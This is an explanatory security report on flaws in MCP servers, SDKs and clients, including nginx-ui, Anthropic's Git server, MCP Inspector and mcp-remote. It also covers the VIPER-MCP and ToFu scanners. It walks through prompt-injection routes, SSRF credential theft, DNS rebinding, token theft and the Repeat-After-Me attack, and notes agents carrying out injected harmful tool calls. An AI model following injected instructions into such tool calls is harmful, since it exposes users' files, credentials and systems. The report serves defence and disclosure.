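Akamai reported the flaw to Alibaba on 17 November 2025. Eight days later Alibaba classified it as "not applicable" and did not change the code. Akamai then took the case to the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that mediates between researchers and suppliers. In July 2026 Alibaba itself issued a CVE record. In the record, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, Alibaba classifies the flaw as an insecure default and lists versions 1.8.0 to 3.1.2 as affected. It names no fixed version, so 3.1.2 may just have been the latest release at the time. Akamai considers all versions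 vulnerable.

Alibaba's score of 5.8 and Pinot's 10.0 are both for a flaw that an attacker can reach over the network with little effort, no account and no help from a user. The scores differ only because of the assumed damage, which for Alibaba is a limited loss of confidential information, with no ability to change or disrupt anything.

### An MCP endpoint in a web server's control panel

nginx is a widely used web server that often stands in front of a company's other applications and passes visitors' requests on to them. nginx-ui is an open-source control panel for it, where administrators edit the configuration and manage certificates on a web page. SC Media gives it more than 11,000 GitHub stars and 430,000 downloads of its Docker image.

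The panel had a login. Its developers then added MCP so that AI tools could operate it too, and this created a second way in. Corgea's *nginx-ui's Unauthenticated MCP Endpoint Allows Remote Nginx Takeover*, a copy of the project's advisory, compares the two new endpoints:

- `/mcp`, which opens a session, checks the caller's internet address against a list of permitted addresses and then requires a login.
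- `/mcp_message`, which receives the tool calls, checks only the list of addresses.

The list is empty by default, and an empty list allows everyone. Both endpoints pass requests to the same function, so an attacker can avoid the login check on one by using the other. NIST's *CVE-2026-33032* (2026) classifies the flaw as CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function. A one-line fix adds the same login check to the second endpoint.

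The endpoint gives access to a dozen tools that read, write and rename configuration files and restart the web server. When a caller adds a configuration file through one of them, nginx loads it immediately. An attacker can rewrite the main configuration to send all traffic through a machine they control and collect passwords and session tokens, even if the applications behind nginx have no flaws. They can also read the existing files to learn which internal servers the company runs, or save a broken configuration to take every site offline.

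The Hacker News (2026) reports that Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security, who found the flaw, used two requests. The first opens a session at `/mcp` and requires a login, and the second uses the session's identifier to call a tool. The advisory's statement that an attacker needs no authentication is therefore slightly too simple. An attacker without an account can get past the login through a different flaw, CVE-2026-27944, which affects versions before 2.3.3 and gives unauthenticated users the keys that decrypt the panel's backups. If only that flaw is fixed, an attacker would presumably need another source for the session identifier.

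The developers released a fix on 15 March 2026 and published the advisory on 30 March. Rapid7 (2026) notes that Pluto Security names 2.3.4 as the first fixed version, while the official CVE record lists everything up to 2.3.5 as affected. Because of this discrepancy, Rapid7 advises users to install 2.3.6.

Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, reported exploitation of this flaw on 13 April. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Nginx-ui MCP Flaw Actively Exploited in the Wild* adds that VulnCheck put the flaw on its list of exploited vulnerabilities, and that Recorded Future counted it among 31 high-impact flaws that attackers exploited during March. If the March date is right, the attacks began before the advisory appeared or within two days of it. The two companies' lists show that attackers targeted nginx-ui servers, but not how many they compromised.

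The nginx-ui developers had for years required a login for ordinary use of these functions. An MCP interface makes existing functions reachable at a new address, where the access checks attached to the old address don't automatically apply. A team that adds MCP to an established product therefore has to repeat every check on the new route or, as with Langflow's file uploads, move the checks into the functions themselves.

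### How a tool fetches an address it should not

In the database and nginx cases, a caller makes use of the server's password or its right to edit files. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the caller makes use of the server's position in the network. A firewall that blocks outsiders usually lets the company's own machines connect to internal services, so if an MCP server on one of those machines has a tool that fetches web addresses, a caller can supply an internal address and receive the response.

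Microsoft's MarkItDown server is a simple example. It converts documents and web pages to plain, lightly formatted text that a model can read. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* describes a finding by the security company BlueRock that the server would fetch any address without restriction, including files on its own disk. If it runs on a virtual machine at Amazon Web Services, an attacker can use this to obtain cloud credentials:

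1. The attacker gets the address of the cloud metadata service into the tool's argument.
2. The MCP server requests that address. The metadata service accepts the request because it comes from the virtual machine itself.
3. The service returns the temporary credentials that Amazon has issued to the machine.
4. The tool converts the answer to text, like any other page, and returns it.
5. The attacker uses the credentials from their own computer, with whatever rights the machine had.

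The attack works on the older version of Amazon's metadata service. The newer version requires a program to first obtain a token through a different type of request, which a tool that only fetches pages usually can't send. Petri reports that most of Amazon's virtual machines still rely on the older version.

Microsoft did not consider the finding a significant risk, because a user would have to employ the tool "outside its intended design and normal usage patterns". That is reasonable for someone converting their own documents on a laptop, but less convincing for a shared cloud server, where whoever supplies the address may be a stranger to the machine's owner. It also assumes that a user picks the address, but a model may take it from an email.

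Checking the address before fetching it isn't enough. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases connects agents to databases and other services. MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), a CVE record that Google issued itself, explains that the Toolbox cleaned up the parameters that callers supplied. But a caller could still supply a path that made the approved service answer with a redirect, an instruction to look for the page at another address. The Toolbox followed redirects without checking the final destination, which could be inside the private network.

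*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google's fix adds lists of permitted and blocked address ranges. The fix also guards against DNS rebinding, in which a website's name leads to a harmless address when the program checks it and to an internal one when the program connects. Both measures check the address the program connects to rather than the text the caller typed.

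### Five fixes and one researcher's account

According to Stanciuc, five organisations fixed this type of flaw in their MCP servers in 2026: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, reported all of the flaws.

The evidence for the five is uneven. Google published a CVE record with a score of 8.0, the affected versions and a credit to Mohiuddin. It knew of no attacks, and CISA recorded none. For JPMorgan, Weaviate and DINUM, Stanciuc relies on what Mohiuddin wrote about the reports and the repairs. Mohiuddin's account may well be right, and outsiders could check the changes where the code is public. But the severity of JPMorgan's flaw and the bank's confirmation, for example, both come from that account.

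JPMorgan's case is the most informative of those accounts. Its documentation-search server has two tools that fetch content. One checked the address against a list of approved websites, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers. The bank introduced the flaw when it added that ability without applying the other tool's check to it. Similarly, a check on one of nginx-ui's two endpoints did not cover the other.

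Other reports name more organisations. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), a Russian article, mentions a flaw, scored at only 2.7, that Rapid7 fixed in one of its tools in September. The French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-97228 and lists the US federal government among those that have acknowledged flaws. Stanciuc instead reports that Mohiuddin described five federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, with findings still open in October. An open finding is an unresolved report, which does not prove that the government agrees with it.

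Both articles present the attacks as malicious instructions that travel from one agent to the next. This follows the theory in Mohiuddin's preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), which describes an attacker who enters through one agent protocol and exploits trust between protocols to use capabilities that only another protocol provides. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers this a form of prompt injection. The choice of term matters little for Google's flaw. A chain of agents is one way to deliver the harmful path, but the same path would have worked if a person had sent it directly, and Google had to repair ordinary code that makes web requests.

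Mohiuddin also claims more broadly that the problem is structural. In May he predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would produce the same flaw, and he regards the five fixes as confirmation. The fixes suggest that the mistake is easy to make. BlueRock's study of more than 7,000 MCP servers, many of which had the same exposure, is better evidence of this, because Mohiuddin was looking for the flaw and Stanciuc doesn't say how many servers he checked without finding it. Neither result shows that MCP is the cause. *Otto Support*, an article by the security testing company Bishop Fox, calls SSRF an old web vulnerability "in new packaging", and web developers were making this mistake long before they built software for AI agents.

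In June 2026 Mohiuddin, writing as Syed (2026), submitted a proposal to the body that sets internet standards. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* argues that the MCP specification defines no binding security requirements. This is an overstatement, because the specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs. But that requirement is general, and a developer can follow it and still ship a server with this flaw. Google's Toolbox, for example, cleaned the path that callers supplied but then followed the redirect.

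## Code flaws that a prompt can reach

A stranger can send requests straight to an exposed nginx-ui panel or Pinot server. Many MCP servers instead run on a developer's laptop and take requests only from an AI application on the same machine. An attacker can still trigger a flaw in one of these by getting text in front of the model:

1. The attacker puts text where the agent will read it, such as a project's README file, a bug report or a web page.
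2. The model follows the attacker's instruction, picks a tool and copies a value from the text into its arguments.
3. The client sends the arguments to the server. It may check that they have the right type, but a file path, a web address and a database query are all text, so a harmful value passes.
4. The server uses the value in a dangerous operation, for example as part of an operating system command.

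The server's developer can't prevent the prompt injection in step 2, but can fix the code flaw in step 4.

### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Git is a program that records changes to source code, and a folder whose history it tracks is called a repository. Anthropic's `mcp-server-git` lets an agent read and change repositories. It is a reference server, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) describes as a demonstration of how to do this safely. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports three flaws in it:

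- **CVE-2025-68145, a missing path check.** A user can start the server with an option that names the one repository the agent may use. Each tool call also contains a path, and the server never compared the two. The agent could therefore work on any repository that the server's account could open.
- **CVE-2025-68143, repositories anywhere.** The `git_init` tool, which creates a repository, accepted any folder. The other tools need an existing repository, so `git_init` opened the rest of the disk to them. An attacker could turn the folder with the user's login keys into a repository and read the keys through Git.
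- **CVE-2025-68144, argument injection.** The `git_diff` tool compares versions of the code, and it passed the name of a version straight to the Git program. Git treats text that starts with a hyphen as an option, and one option writes the comparison to a file. An attacker could use it to overwrite a file, usually with nothing, because the comparison was usually empty.

When an attacker reads a file this way, its contents go into the model's context. The attacker still needs another tool, such as one that sends email, to get the contents out.

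The missing path check mattered only to users who had set the option and relied on it, because without that option the server had no limit to enforce.

### From file access to code execution

None of the three flaws runs an attacker's code directly. Cyata got such code to run by adding a tool that writes files, either Anthropic's Filesystem server or the file-writing feature of an AI code editor. The agent first creates a repository in a folder it can write to. It then uses the file tool to put the attacker's command in the repository's configuration as a filter, which Git runs when the agent adds a file.

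Cyata first considered Git's hooks, which are scripts that run at set moments. Unlike filters, hooks need executable permission, which the file tools don't set.

A reviewer who examined only the Filesystem server would have seen an ordinary file write. The danger came from having both servers in one session, the risk the MCP project describes on its blog. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Yao et al., 2026) tests for flaws of this kind, in which one tool stores data that another later uses as input. Programs that test each tool separately can miss these flaws.

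### Six months from report to fix

Cyata reported the path problems to Anthropic on 24 June 2025. The next day Anthropic marked the report "informative", meaning it did not accept the report as a vulnerability. Cyata kept looking for more serious consequences and sent a second report on 6 July with the argument injection and the route to code execution. Anthropic reopened the case later that month and accepted it in September. The CVE records appeared on 17 December.

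The maintainers removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25 because the server is meant only for existing repositories, according to OSV's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025). Deleting an unnecessary tool is more reliable than adding a check to it.

The December release fixed the other two flaws. According to *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025) from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), `git_diff` and `git_checkout`, which shared one of the flaws, now reject any value that starts with a hyphen. Both also check that the value names a real version before they run the command. The server now works out where the permitted repository and the requested path really lead before comparing them, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68145 Detail*. Otherwise, a link inside the permitted folder could lead outside it undetected.

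The CVE records list 2025.12.17 as the fixed version, but they were published before that version was released. GitLab lists every version before 2025.12.18 as affected, and Cyata also tells users to install 2025.12.18 or later.

In September 2026 the same mistake turned up in an unrelated project, `git-mcp-server`. OSV's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* (2026) reports that three of the server's tools accept values with a leading hyphen, which lets an attacker write files outside the repository.

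### Medium, High or Critical

The three flaws in Anthropic's server have lower severity ratings in the advisories and CVE records than in most accounts. GitHub, which issued the records, rated all three medium under CVSS 4.0. Scores under the older CVSS 3.1 are higher.

| CVE record | Flaw | GitHub's score (CVSS 4.0) | Score under CVSS 3.1 | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Repository in any folder | 6.5, medium | 8.8, high | 2025.9.25 |
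| CVE-2025-68144 | Argument injection | 6.3, medium | 7.1, high | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Missing path check | 6.4, medium | 9.1, critical | 2025.12.18 |

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026), a study of 24 CVE records, labels all three "Critical". Only the 9.1 score for the missing path check supports that label, and it depends on a doubtful assumption. NVD assumed that an attack on the missing path check requires no action from a user (CIRCL, *FKIE_CVE-2025-68145*, 2025), but that an attack on `git_init` does (GCVE, *FKIE_CVE-2025-68143*, 2025). In both attacks, a user's agent has to read the attacker's text. If NVD had assumed that both require user action, the path flaw would have scored 8.1, which is high but not critical.

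He and colleagues also describe the `git_diff` flaw as shell command injection, in which the attacker adds a command. The CVE record classifies it as CWE-88, argument injection, in which the attacker can only choose options for a command the server was already going to run. Cyata's findings support that classification. If `git_diff` had accepted whole commands, the researchers would not have needed filters and a second server to run code.

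VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* gives the other project's version of the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.7, while GitHub gave Anthropic's version 6.3, although the code mistakes are almost the same. VulnCheck counted the overwritten file as damage to the server itself and assumed no user was involved, whereas GitHub counted it as damage to other systems and assumed a user was involved. A team that ranks its repairs by score alone would fix the other project's flaw long before Anthropic's.

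### How VIPER-MCP searches for flaws

Cyata's researchers found their flaws by reading the code. VIPER-MCP, which Sun and colleagues presented in May 2026, automates the search and then tests whether a prompt can trigger what it finds:

1. **Trace the data.** VIPER-MCP treats every tool parameter as the attacker's and follows it through the code with CodeQL, a program for analysing source code. It raises an alert if the value can reach a dangerous function without passing a check it recognises. Its list contains 93 such functions for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python, all of which run commands, fetch web addresses or access files.
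2. **Find the tool.** An alert identifies a file and a line, but an agent needs the name of a tool. A second analysis finds the smallest function around that line, confirms the data flow and links the function to a tool.
3. **Write prompts.** A language model drafts four prompts that should make an agent call the tool with a harmful value. Each has a different style, for example a routine work step or a request to diagnose a fault.
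4. **Run them.** A test agent receives each prompt and calls the real server. VIPER-MCP has modified the server so that it records what reaches the dangerous functions.
5. **Score and revise.** A model gives each prompt up to 10 points for leading the agent to the right tool and up to 10 for how far the harmful value got. If the agent chose the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewrites the story around the request. If the tool was right but the value did not arrive intact, it changes only the value.
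6. **Confirm the effect.** In the large scan, a flaw counted only if the value reached the dangerous function and did something observable.

To choose which prompt to develop next, VIPER-MCP adds the two scores and subtracts penalties. A prompt loses half a point each time VIPER-MCP selects it, and every prompt for the same alert loses another half point. This stops the search from spending all its time on one promising alert.

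Sun and colleagues measured what each part of the program contributes on 130 servers with known flaws. The full program triggered a flaw in 120 of them, compared with 85 without the step that links alerts to tools and 77 when it chose the next prompt at random instead of by score.

### The file name that ran a command in bytebot

The most popular project among the study's examples is bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer inside a Docker container. It has about 11,000 GitHub stars and offers 16 tools through MCP. One of these tools writes a file and takes the file's location and contents as arguments.

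To save the file, the server inserts the location into the text of an operating system command without checking the location or neutralising characters with special meaning in commands. An attacker can supply a location that ends the intended command early and starts another. The server runs its file commands with administrator rights, so the attacker's command also has those rights. In the demonstration, a request to save a configuration file opened an interactive session that gave the attacker full control inside the container.

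The tool's description doesn't reveal the problem, because the tool is meant to write files. A scanner that reads only descriptions would have to flag every tool that writes files or none of them. The container limits the damage to what bytebot can reach, but a desktop agent may well be logged in to its user's accounts.

### How much the model gets in the way

A model often changes a value before passing it on, which gives the server some accidental protection. In one case from Sun and colleagues, a tool on the `lanhu-mcp` server took a project's web address and used the project number in it as part of a file path. When a prompt replaced the number with a path to another folder, the agent put a normal number back. VIPER-MCP got past this on its fourth attempt by placing the path inside an address that otherwise looked valid.

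In another case, the attack needed a quotation mark in exactly the right place, and the agent kept correcting it. It took eight rounds before the agent passed on the text unchanged and the command had a visible effect. A single attempt will often fail, but an attacker who can test prompts on a copy of the server can keep trying until one works.

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Repeat-After-Me. Agent frameworks recognise a tool call by its format in the model's output. The attacker writes a complete call in that format and asks the model to repeat it word for word. The model only copies text, but the framework treats the copy as a real call and runs it with the attacker's arguments. The researchers reproduced the attack on six frameworks, including LangGraph, Microsoft's AutoGen and CrewAI.

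The choice of model mattered less for defence than for attack. Sun and colleagues tried five models as both the attacker and the agent under attack on the 130 vulnerable servers: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, and one model each from the Llama, Qwen and GLM families. With GPT-5.4-mini writing and judging the attacks, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 83 to 88 servers, whichever model controlled the test agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker, it triggered flaws in two servers at most because the model refused to write the prompts. Flaws were still triggered in 83 servers when Claude Haiku 4.5 controlled the agent under attack, which suggests that a model that refuses to write an attack may still carry out one that looks like ordinary work.

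The full program triggered flaws in 120 servers when it used the larger, more capable GPT-5.4 as the attacking model, considerably more than with the smaller model. The test agents chose and called tools on their own. Requiring a person to approve each call might have stopped some of the attacks.

### How the error rates were measured

Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with MCPSafetyScanner, which uses several cooperating agents to probe a running server, and Cisco's MCP Scanner, which mainly checks a server's tool descriptions and settings. They ran all three on the 130 vulnerable servers and on another 130 in which two security experts had found no flaws of the relevant types.

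| Scanner | Sound servers flagged | Vulnerable servers missed |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 of 130 | 10 of 130 (7.7%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 of 130 (43.1%) | 83 of 130 (63.8%) |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 32 of 130 (24.6%) | 95 of 130 (73.1%) |

The 7.7% miss rate is too favourable. Of the 130 vulnerable servers, 67 were included because VIPER-MCP had found their flaws. Only the other 63, taken from public CVE records, test whether it finds flaws that others discovered. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to flaw types that VIPER-MCP does not model, such as SQL injection. Its own discoveries are all of types it models, so the ten misses must be among the 63, a miss rate of about 16%.

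Even the 16% figure applies only to servers the researchers could rebuild and run. The comparison is also biased against the other two scanners, since more than half of the test flaws were included because the competing scanner had found them. But the Cisco scanner is still weak for this purpose, because most of these flaws are in the code and don't show up in tool descriptions.

VIPER-MCP covers command injection, SSRF and path traversal in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, the languages of about 84% of the MCP projects the researchers collected. It does not look for missing logins or faulty permission checks. It would therefore not have reported the open endpoint in nginx-ui, Pinot's missing login or the SQL injection in Apache Doris.

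### Tools that are supposed to run commands

Sun and colleagues don't count tools that are meant to run commands as vulnerable, because developers could fix them only by removing that ability. These tools are at least as dangerous to the user as vulnerable ones, since an attacker needs only a prompt injection. The remedy is to restrict or isolate the tool, or to keep it disconnected from any agent that reads strangers' text.

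VIPER-MCP does not always apply the exclusion rule. When Ananto and colleagues ran it on 273 servers, it confirmed 11 exploits, but four were in tools meant to run code or commands, so they are false alarms under the rule. One of these tools runs scripts in AppleScript, the Mac's automation language. The test agent used a script to read a system file, and VIPER-MCP's judge classified that as an attack. The original test, by contrast, found no false alarms in 130 servers.

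Because of them, a person should check what a tool is for before accepting VIPER-MCP's result. They don't mean that a third of the program's published findings are wrong, since Sun and colleagues reported those findings to developers and 67 received CVE numbers.

### The study behind the 253 flaws

In October 2026 the news site GBHackers reported 253 vulnerabilities in 118 MCP servers. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) summarises the *ToFu* study. ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that sends many unusual inputs to software and checks for failures.

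Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool can return a forbidden file without crashing. ToFu therefore starts by determining what each tool should refuse to do. The language model GPT-4.1 reads the tool's description and selects from 74 prepared checks. For example, if an argument is described as "a file within the workspace", the tool should reject paths that lead outside it. ToFu then calls the tool with varying inputs for 60 seconds and uses fixed rules, not the model, to decide whether the tool failed a check.

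ToFu reported 508 possible flaws. The researchers reviewed them by hand, dropped 103 that were not vulnerabilities and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253:

| Type | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection | 58 |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

Reflected output occurs when a tool returns the caller's text without neutralising characters that a web page would treat as code. It does harm only if a program later displays the result as a web page. Log injection lets a caller add false lines to a server's log, which can mislead an investigator but rarely gives access to anything. These two types together account for more than two thirds of the total, while the types that VIPER-MCP looks for account for 74.

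The two programs also use different standards of proof. ToFu calls each tool directly and assumes an attacker can put any value in the tool's arguments. VIPER-MCP has to get a model to pass the value. Excluding tools meant to run code, it confirmed flaws in only seven of the 273 servers. Some of the difference must come from flaws that are hard to reach through a model, but some comes from weak attempts. On a server called `directus-mcp`, VIPER-MCP's code analysis found the suspicious path, but its agent tried only a harmless public address and confirmed nothing. ToFu sent internal addresses and reported SSRF. Sun and colleagues list an SSRF flaw in a server of the same name, so VIPER-MCP may well have found it on another run.

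ToFu's results vary too. In three identical runs, it reported between 427 and 436 possible flaws, but only 342 appeared in all three. A server that passes one scan by either program may still have a flaw that the next scan would find.

A few servers damaged the machine that was testing them. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions it had not opened.

### What 106 in 39,884 says about prevalence

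VIPER-MCP's main scan covered 39,884 public repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 376 repositories. This figure is a minimum, so it doesn't establish that MCP servers are mostly safe. It leaves out flaws that were already public, flaw types that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover and flaws that its prompts failed to trigger.

It also counts repositories, many of which may never have run during the scan. Sun and colleagues do not report how many servers started. In a separate study, Ananto and colleagues could install and connect to only 482 of 1,404 repositories that offered tools, and only 273 completed a tool call without an error such as a missing password. If a similar share failed in VIPER-MCP's scan, the rate among the servers it actually tested would be several times higher.

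VIPER-MCP has seven credible confirmations among the 273 servers, or about one server in 40, which is ten times the rate in the large scan. These servers all ran and had at least ten GitHub stars each, so they are a better guide than the large scan to software that people use, but seven cases are too few for a precise estimate.

ToFu's figure, by contrast, is too high. ToFu found flaws in 118 of 273 servers, or 43%, but the 273 include only servers where at least one tool accepted a hostile input and reported success. This excludes servers that correctly rejected every hostile input. Of all 1,404 repositories with tools, at least 8% had flaws. Most of these flaws are of the milder types, so neither percentage is the share of servers that an attacker could take over.

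Both studies count each project once, regardless of how many users it has, so they can't show how many people are at risk. They also have to run a server to test it, and a server that needs a company's database or cloud account usually won't work without one. Because the researchers had not connected a Google account, only one tool succeeded in ToFu's test of a Google Workspace server. Servers connected to privileged assets are therefore the most likely to go untested in these scans.

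## Attacks on agent software that is not exposed to the internet

An attacker can reach a program on a private machine by getting a model to read the right text, as with Anthropic's Git server. Two other routes don't involve a model. The user's browser runs code from every website it opens, and that code can try to contact other programs on the same computer. An MCP client also has to process whatever a server sends back, even if the server is hostile. In both cases the connection starts on the user's side, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections does not stop either attack.

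| CVE record | Software | What carries the attack in | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-49596 | MCP Inspector | A web page | 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2025-66414 | MCP TypeScript SDK | A web page, through DNS rebinding | 1.24.0 |
| CVE-2025-66416 | MCP Python SDK | A web page, through DNS rebinding | 1.23.0 |
| CVE-2026-59950 | MCP Python SDK, WebSocket transport | A web page | 1.28.1 |
| CVE-2026-25253 | OpenClaw | A link | 2026.1.29 |
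| CVE-2025-6514 | mcp-remote | A hostile MCP server | Later than 0.1.15 |
| None by 29 September 2026 | MCP Python SDK, login functions | A hostile MCP server | 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 |

### A web page that started programs through MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's open-source tool for testing and debugging MCP servers. It consists of a page in the developer's browser and a background program, called the proxy, that passes the page's requests to the server under test. If that server uses the STDIO transport, the proxy starts it by running a command that the page sends.

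Before version 0.14.1, MCP Inspector had no authentication between its web page and its proxy. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) explains that anyone who could send the proxy a request could therefore make it launch a command. An untrusted web page open in another browser tab could send such a request.

Browsers limit such interference through the same-origin policy, which lets a page read replies only from its own origin, meaning the combination of protocol, host name and port in its address. The policy mostly restricts reading, so a page can still send simple requests to other addresses, including addresses on the same computer. Sending a request was enough to attack the Inspector, because the proxy ran the command when the request arrived and the attacker did not need the reply.

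OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) gives the flaw in MCP Inspector a CVSS score of 9.4. Although the tool runs locally, the score is based on an attacker being able to reach it over the network without an account, while the user does only something passive, such as opening a page. Tenable, whose researchers found the flaw, counted more than 38,000 downloads of the tool a week.

The record of the Inspector flaw appeared in June 2025, ten months before OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about commands in STDIO configurations. Nobody disputed the Inspector flaw, because it let a stranger supply the command. Tenable's account describes a discovery made through research, not an attack on a real user.

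### How DNS rebinding works

An attacker who wants to use an MCP server's tools usually needs to read its replies, for example to see the list of tools or the contents of a file. The same-origin policy prevents that. MCP messages are also in a format, JSON, that a browser will normally not send to another origin until that origin has given permission. DNS rebinding gets around both obstacles. It exploits the domain name system (DNS), which translates a website's name into a numerical address:

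1. A developer runs an MCP server on their own computer, at port 8000 for example. It uses the HTTP transport, requires no login and accepts connections only from the same machine.
2. The developer opens a website that the attacker controls, also at port 8000. The attacker runs the DNS server for the site's name as well, and has it return the site's real address with an instruction to remember the answer for only a few seconds.
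3. The page loads and its script starts to run. The attacker now changes the DNS answer to 127.0.0.1, the address that on every computer means the computer itself.
4. The script sends another request to the website's name. The browser looks the name up again, gets 127.0.0.1 and connects to the developer's MCP server.
5. The protocol, name and port are the same as before, so the browser treats the MCP server as part of the attacker's website. The script can send it any message and read the replies.

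The script can then list the server's tools and call them. If a tool queries a production database, the website can run the same queries.

The server can detect the trick because the browser still puts the attacker's domain name in the request's `Host` header, and a server meant only for local use should never receive a request for any name but its own. The official TypeScript SDK included a check for this, but it was off by default before version 1.24.0. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), a server was vulnerable if it ran locally over HTTP without authentication and with the check off. Developers who think of a local server as private have little reason to add authentication, so this combination was probably common.

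The MCP specification requires servers to verify the `Origin` header. A developer who used the official SDK with its default settings could break this security rule without knowing it.

The Python SDK had the same default. Version 1.23.0 turns the protection on automatically, but only for servers created with the SDK's high-level `FastMCP` function and assigned to a local address. GitLab notes that developers with custom, lower-level configurations still have to set it up themselves. The update also did not cover an older transport based on WebSockets. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59950* (2026) explains that this transport checked neither header and that the SDK offered no way to enable the checks. The record was published in July 2026, seven months after the fix for the other transports, and scores the vulnerability 7.6 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 under the older formula.

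The advisories for these flaws describe what a malicious website could do but do not mention any victims. An attack would be hard to notice afterwards, because the server's log would show ordinary tool calls from the developer's own computer.

### Links and page visits that give away a token

Besides using a local program directly from the browser, an attacker can use the browser to steal an access token, the text that proves a caller has permission, and then act with the token's permissions.

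OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer. Owners give it tasks through chat apps or a control page in the browser. It can typically read their messages and files and run commands, so its token is worth about as much as the owner's unlocked laptop. In CVE-2026-25253 the attacker needs the owner to open a link:

1. The link opens the control page and includes the address of a server that the attacker runs.
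2. The control page takes this address for the agent's gateway, the component that receives instructions. It connects without asking the owner and sends the stored token.
3. The attacker uses the token to give instructions to the real gateway.

Restricting the gateway to local connections does not prevent this attack, because the owner's browser makes the outgoing connection that discloses the token. The browser can also relay the attacker's instructions to the gateway. The person who found the flaw demonstrated the attack.

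Cato Networks (2025) describes a similar weakness in organisations that use the MCP SDK to run a shared internal login service. This OAuth server issues the tokens that connect developers and agents to code repositories. By default, the SDK's endpoints for registering an application, approving a login and issuing a token accepted requests from any website. The SDK also did not strictly check the address to which it sent the result of a login.

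In Cato's scenario, which has no reported victim, a developer who has already signed in visits a malicious site. The page registers itself as a new application, completes the login in the background and receives a valid token. Such tokens often let developers copy repositories, start builds and sign finished software. An attacker could therefore use a single page visit to alter what the company ships to its customers.

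### A login address that became a command

Users choose which MCP servers to connect to but often know little about who runs them. They may copy an address from a tutorial or public directory. Attackers can also take over a server that was previously legitimate.

`mcp-remote` is a program that lets AI applications such as Claude Desktop use remote MCP servers. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) traces CVE-2025-6514 to how `mcp-remote` handles logins. A server that requires a login sends `mcp-remote` the address of a login page in a field named `authorization_endpoint`. `mcp-remote` then asks the operating system to open that address in the user's browser.

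`mcp-remote` did not check that the address a server sent was an ordinary web address, so a hostile server could send one that ran a command on the user's machine. Operating systems can open addresses that point to programs on the computer, and characters in an address can have a special meaning if the client passes it to the operating system as part of a command.

The attack happens while the client is still connecting, before the user has seen a list of tools or approved a call. It lets a remote server, which is supposed to run elsewhere and only exchange messages, run code on the user's computer. Someone who installs a local MCP server also lets another person's code run on their computer, but may examine it first.

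JFrog scores the flaw 9.6 and warns that it can give an attacker full control of the machine. It affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. JFrog offers no workaround, so users have to update.

Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* points out that all desktop and command-line MCP clients have to open a browser to complete such a login. The standard functions for this, such as Python's `webbrowser`, are generally safe, but some third-party libraries are not. A developer who uses one may not realise that opening a page involves an operating system command.

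CISA rated the exploitation of CVE-2025-6514 "none", according to GCVE (2025). It did so 24 minutes after the record appeared, so the rating does not show whether attackers exploited the vulnerability in the months that followed.

### How the Python SDK sent secrets to the wrong place

The `mcp-remote` flaw came from one field in a server's login information. In September 2026, the maintainers of the official MCP Python SDK fixed a flaw involving another field, the address where the client sends its credentials.

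An MCP client often starts with nothing but a server's address. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth clients* describes how the SDK discovers the rest:

1. The client sends a request without a token, and the MCP server refuses it.
2. The client fetches a document from the MCP server that names the authorization server, the service responsible for logins.
3. The client fetches the authorization server's details. These include the addresses of the login page and of the token endpoint, which issues access tokens.
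4. The user signs in and approves the request, and the client receives a one-time authorization code.
5. The client sends the code to the token endpoint and receives an access token.

In step 5 the client may also send a client secret, a kind of password for the application itself. The MCP server's answer in step 2 determines where the client sends all of this, and affected versions of the SDK did not always check that answer.

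The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes two ways to exploit this. A hostile MCP server could name a login service that the attacker runs, or it could supply login details that name the user's real service but give the attacker's address for the token endpoint. In the second case, the user signs in on the genuine page and sees no sign of a problem, but the client then sends the code to the attacker.

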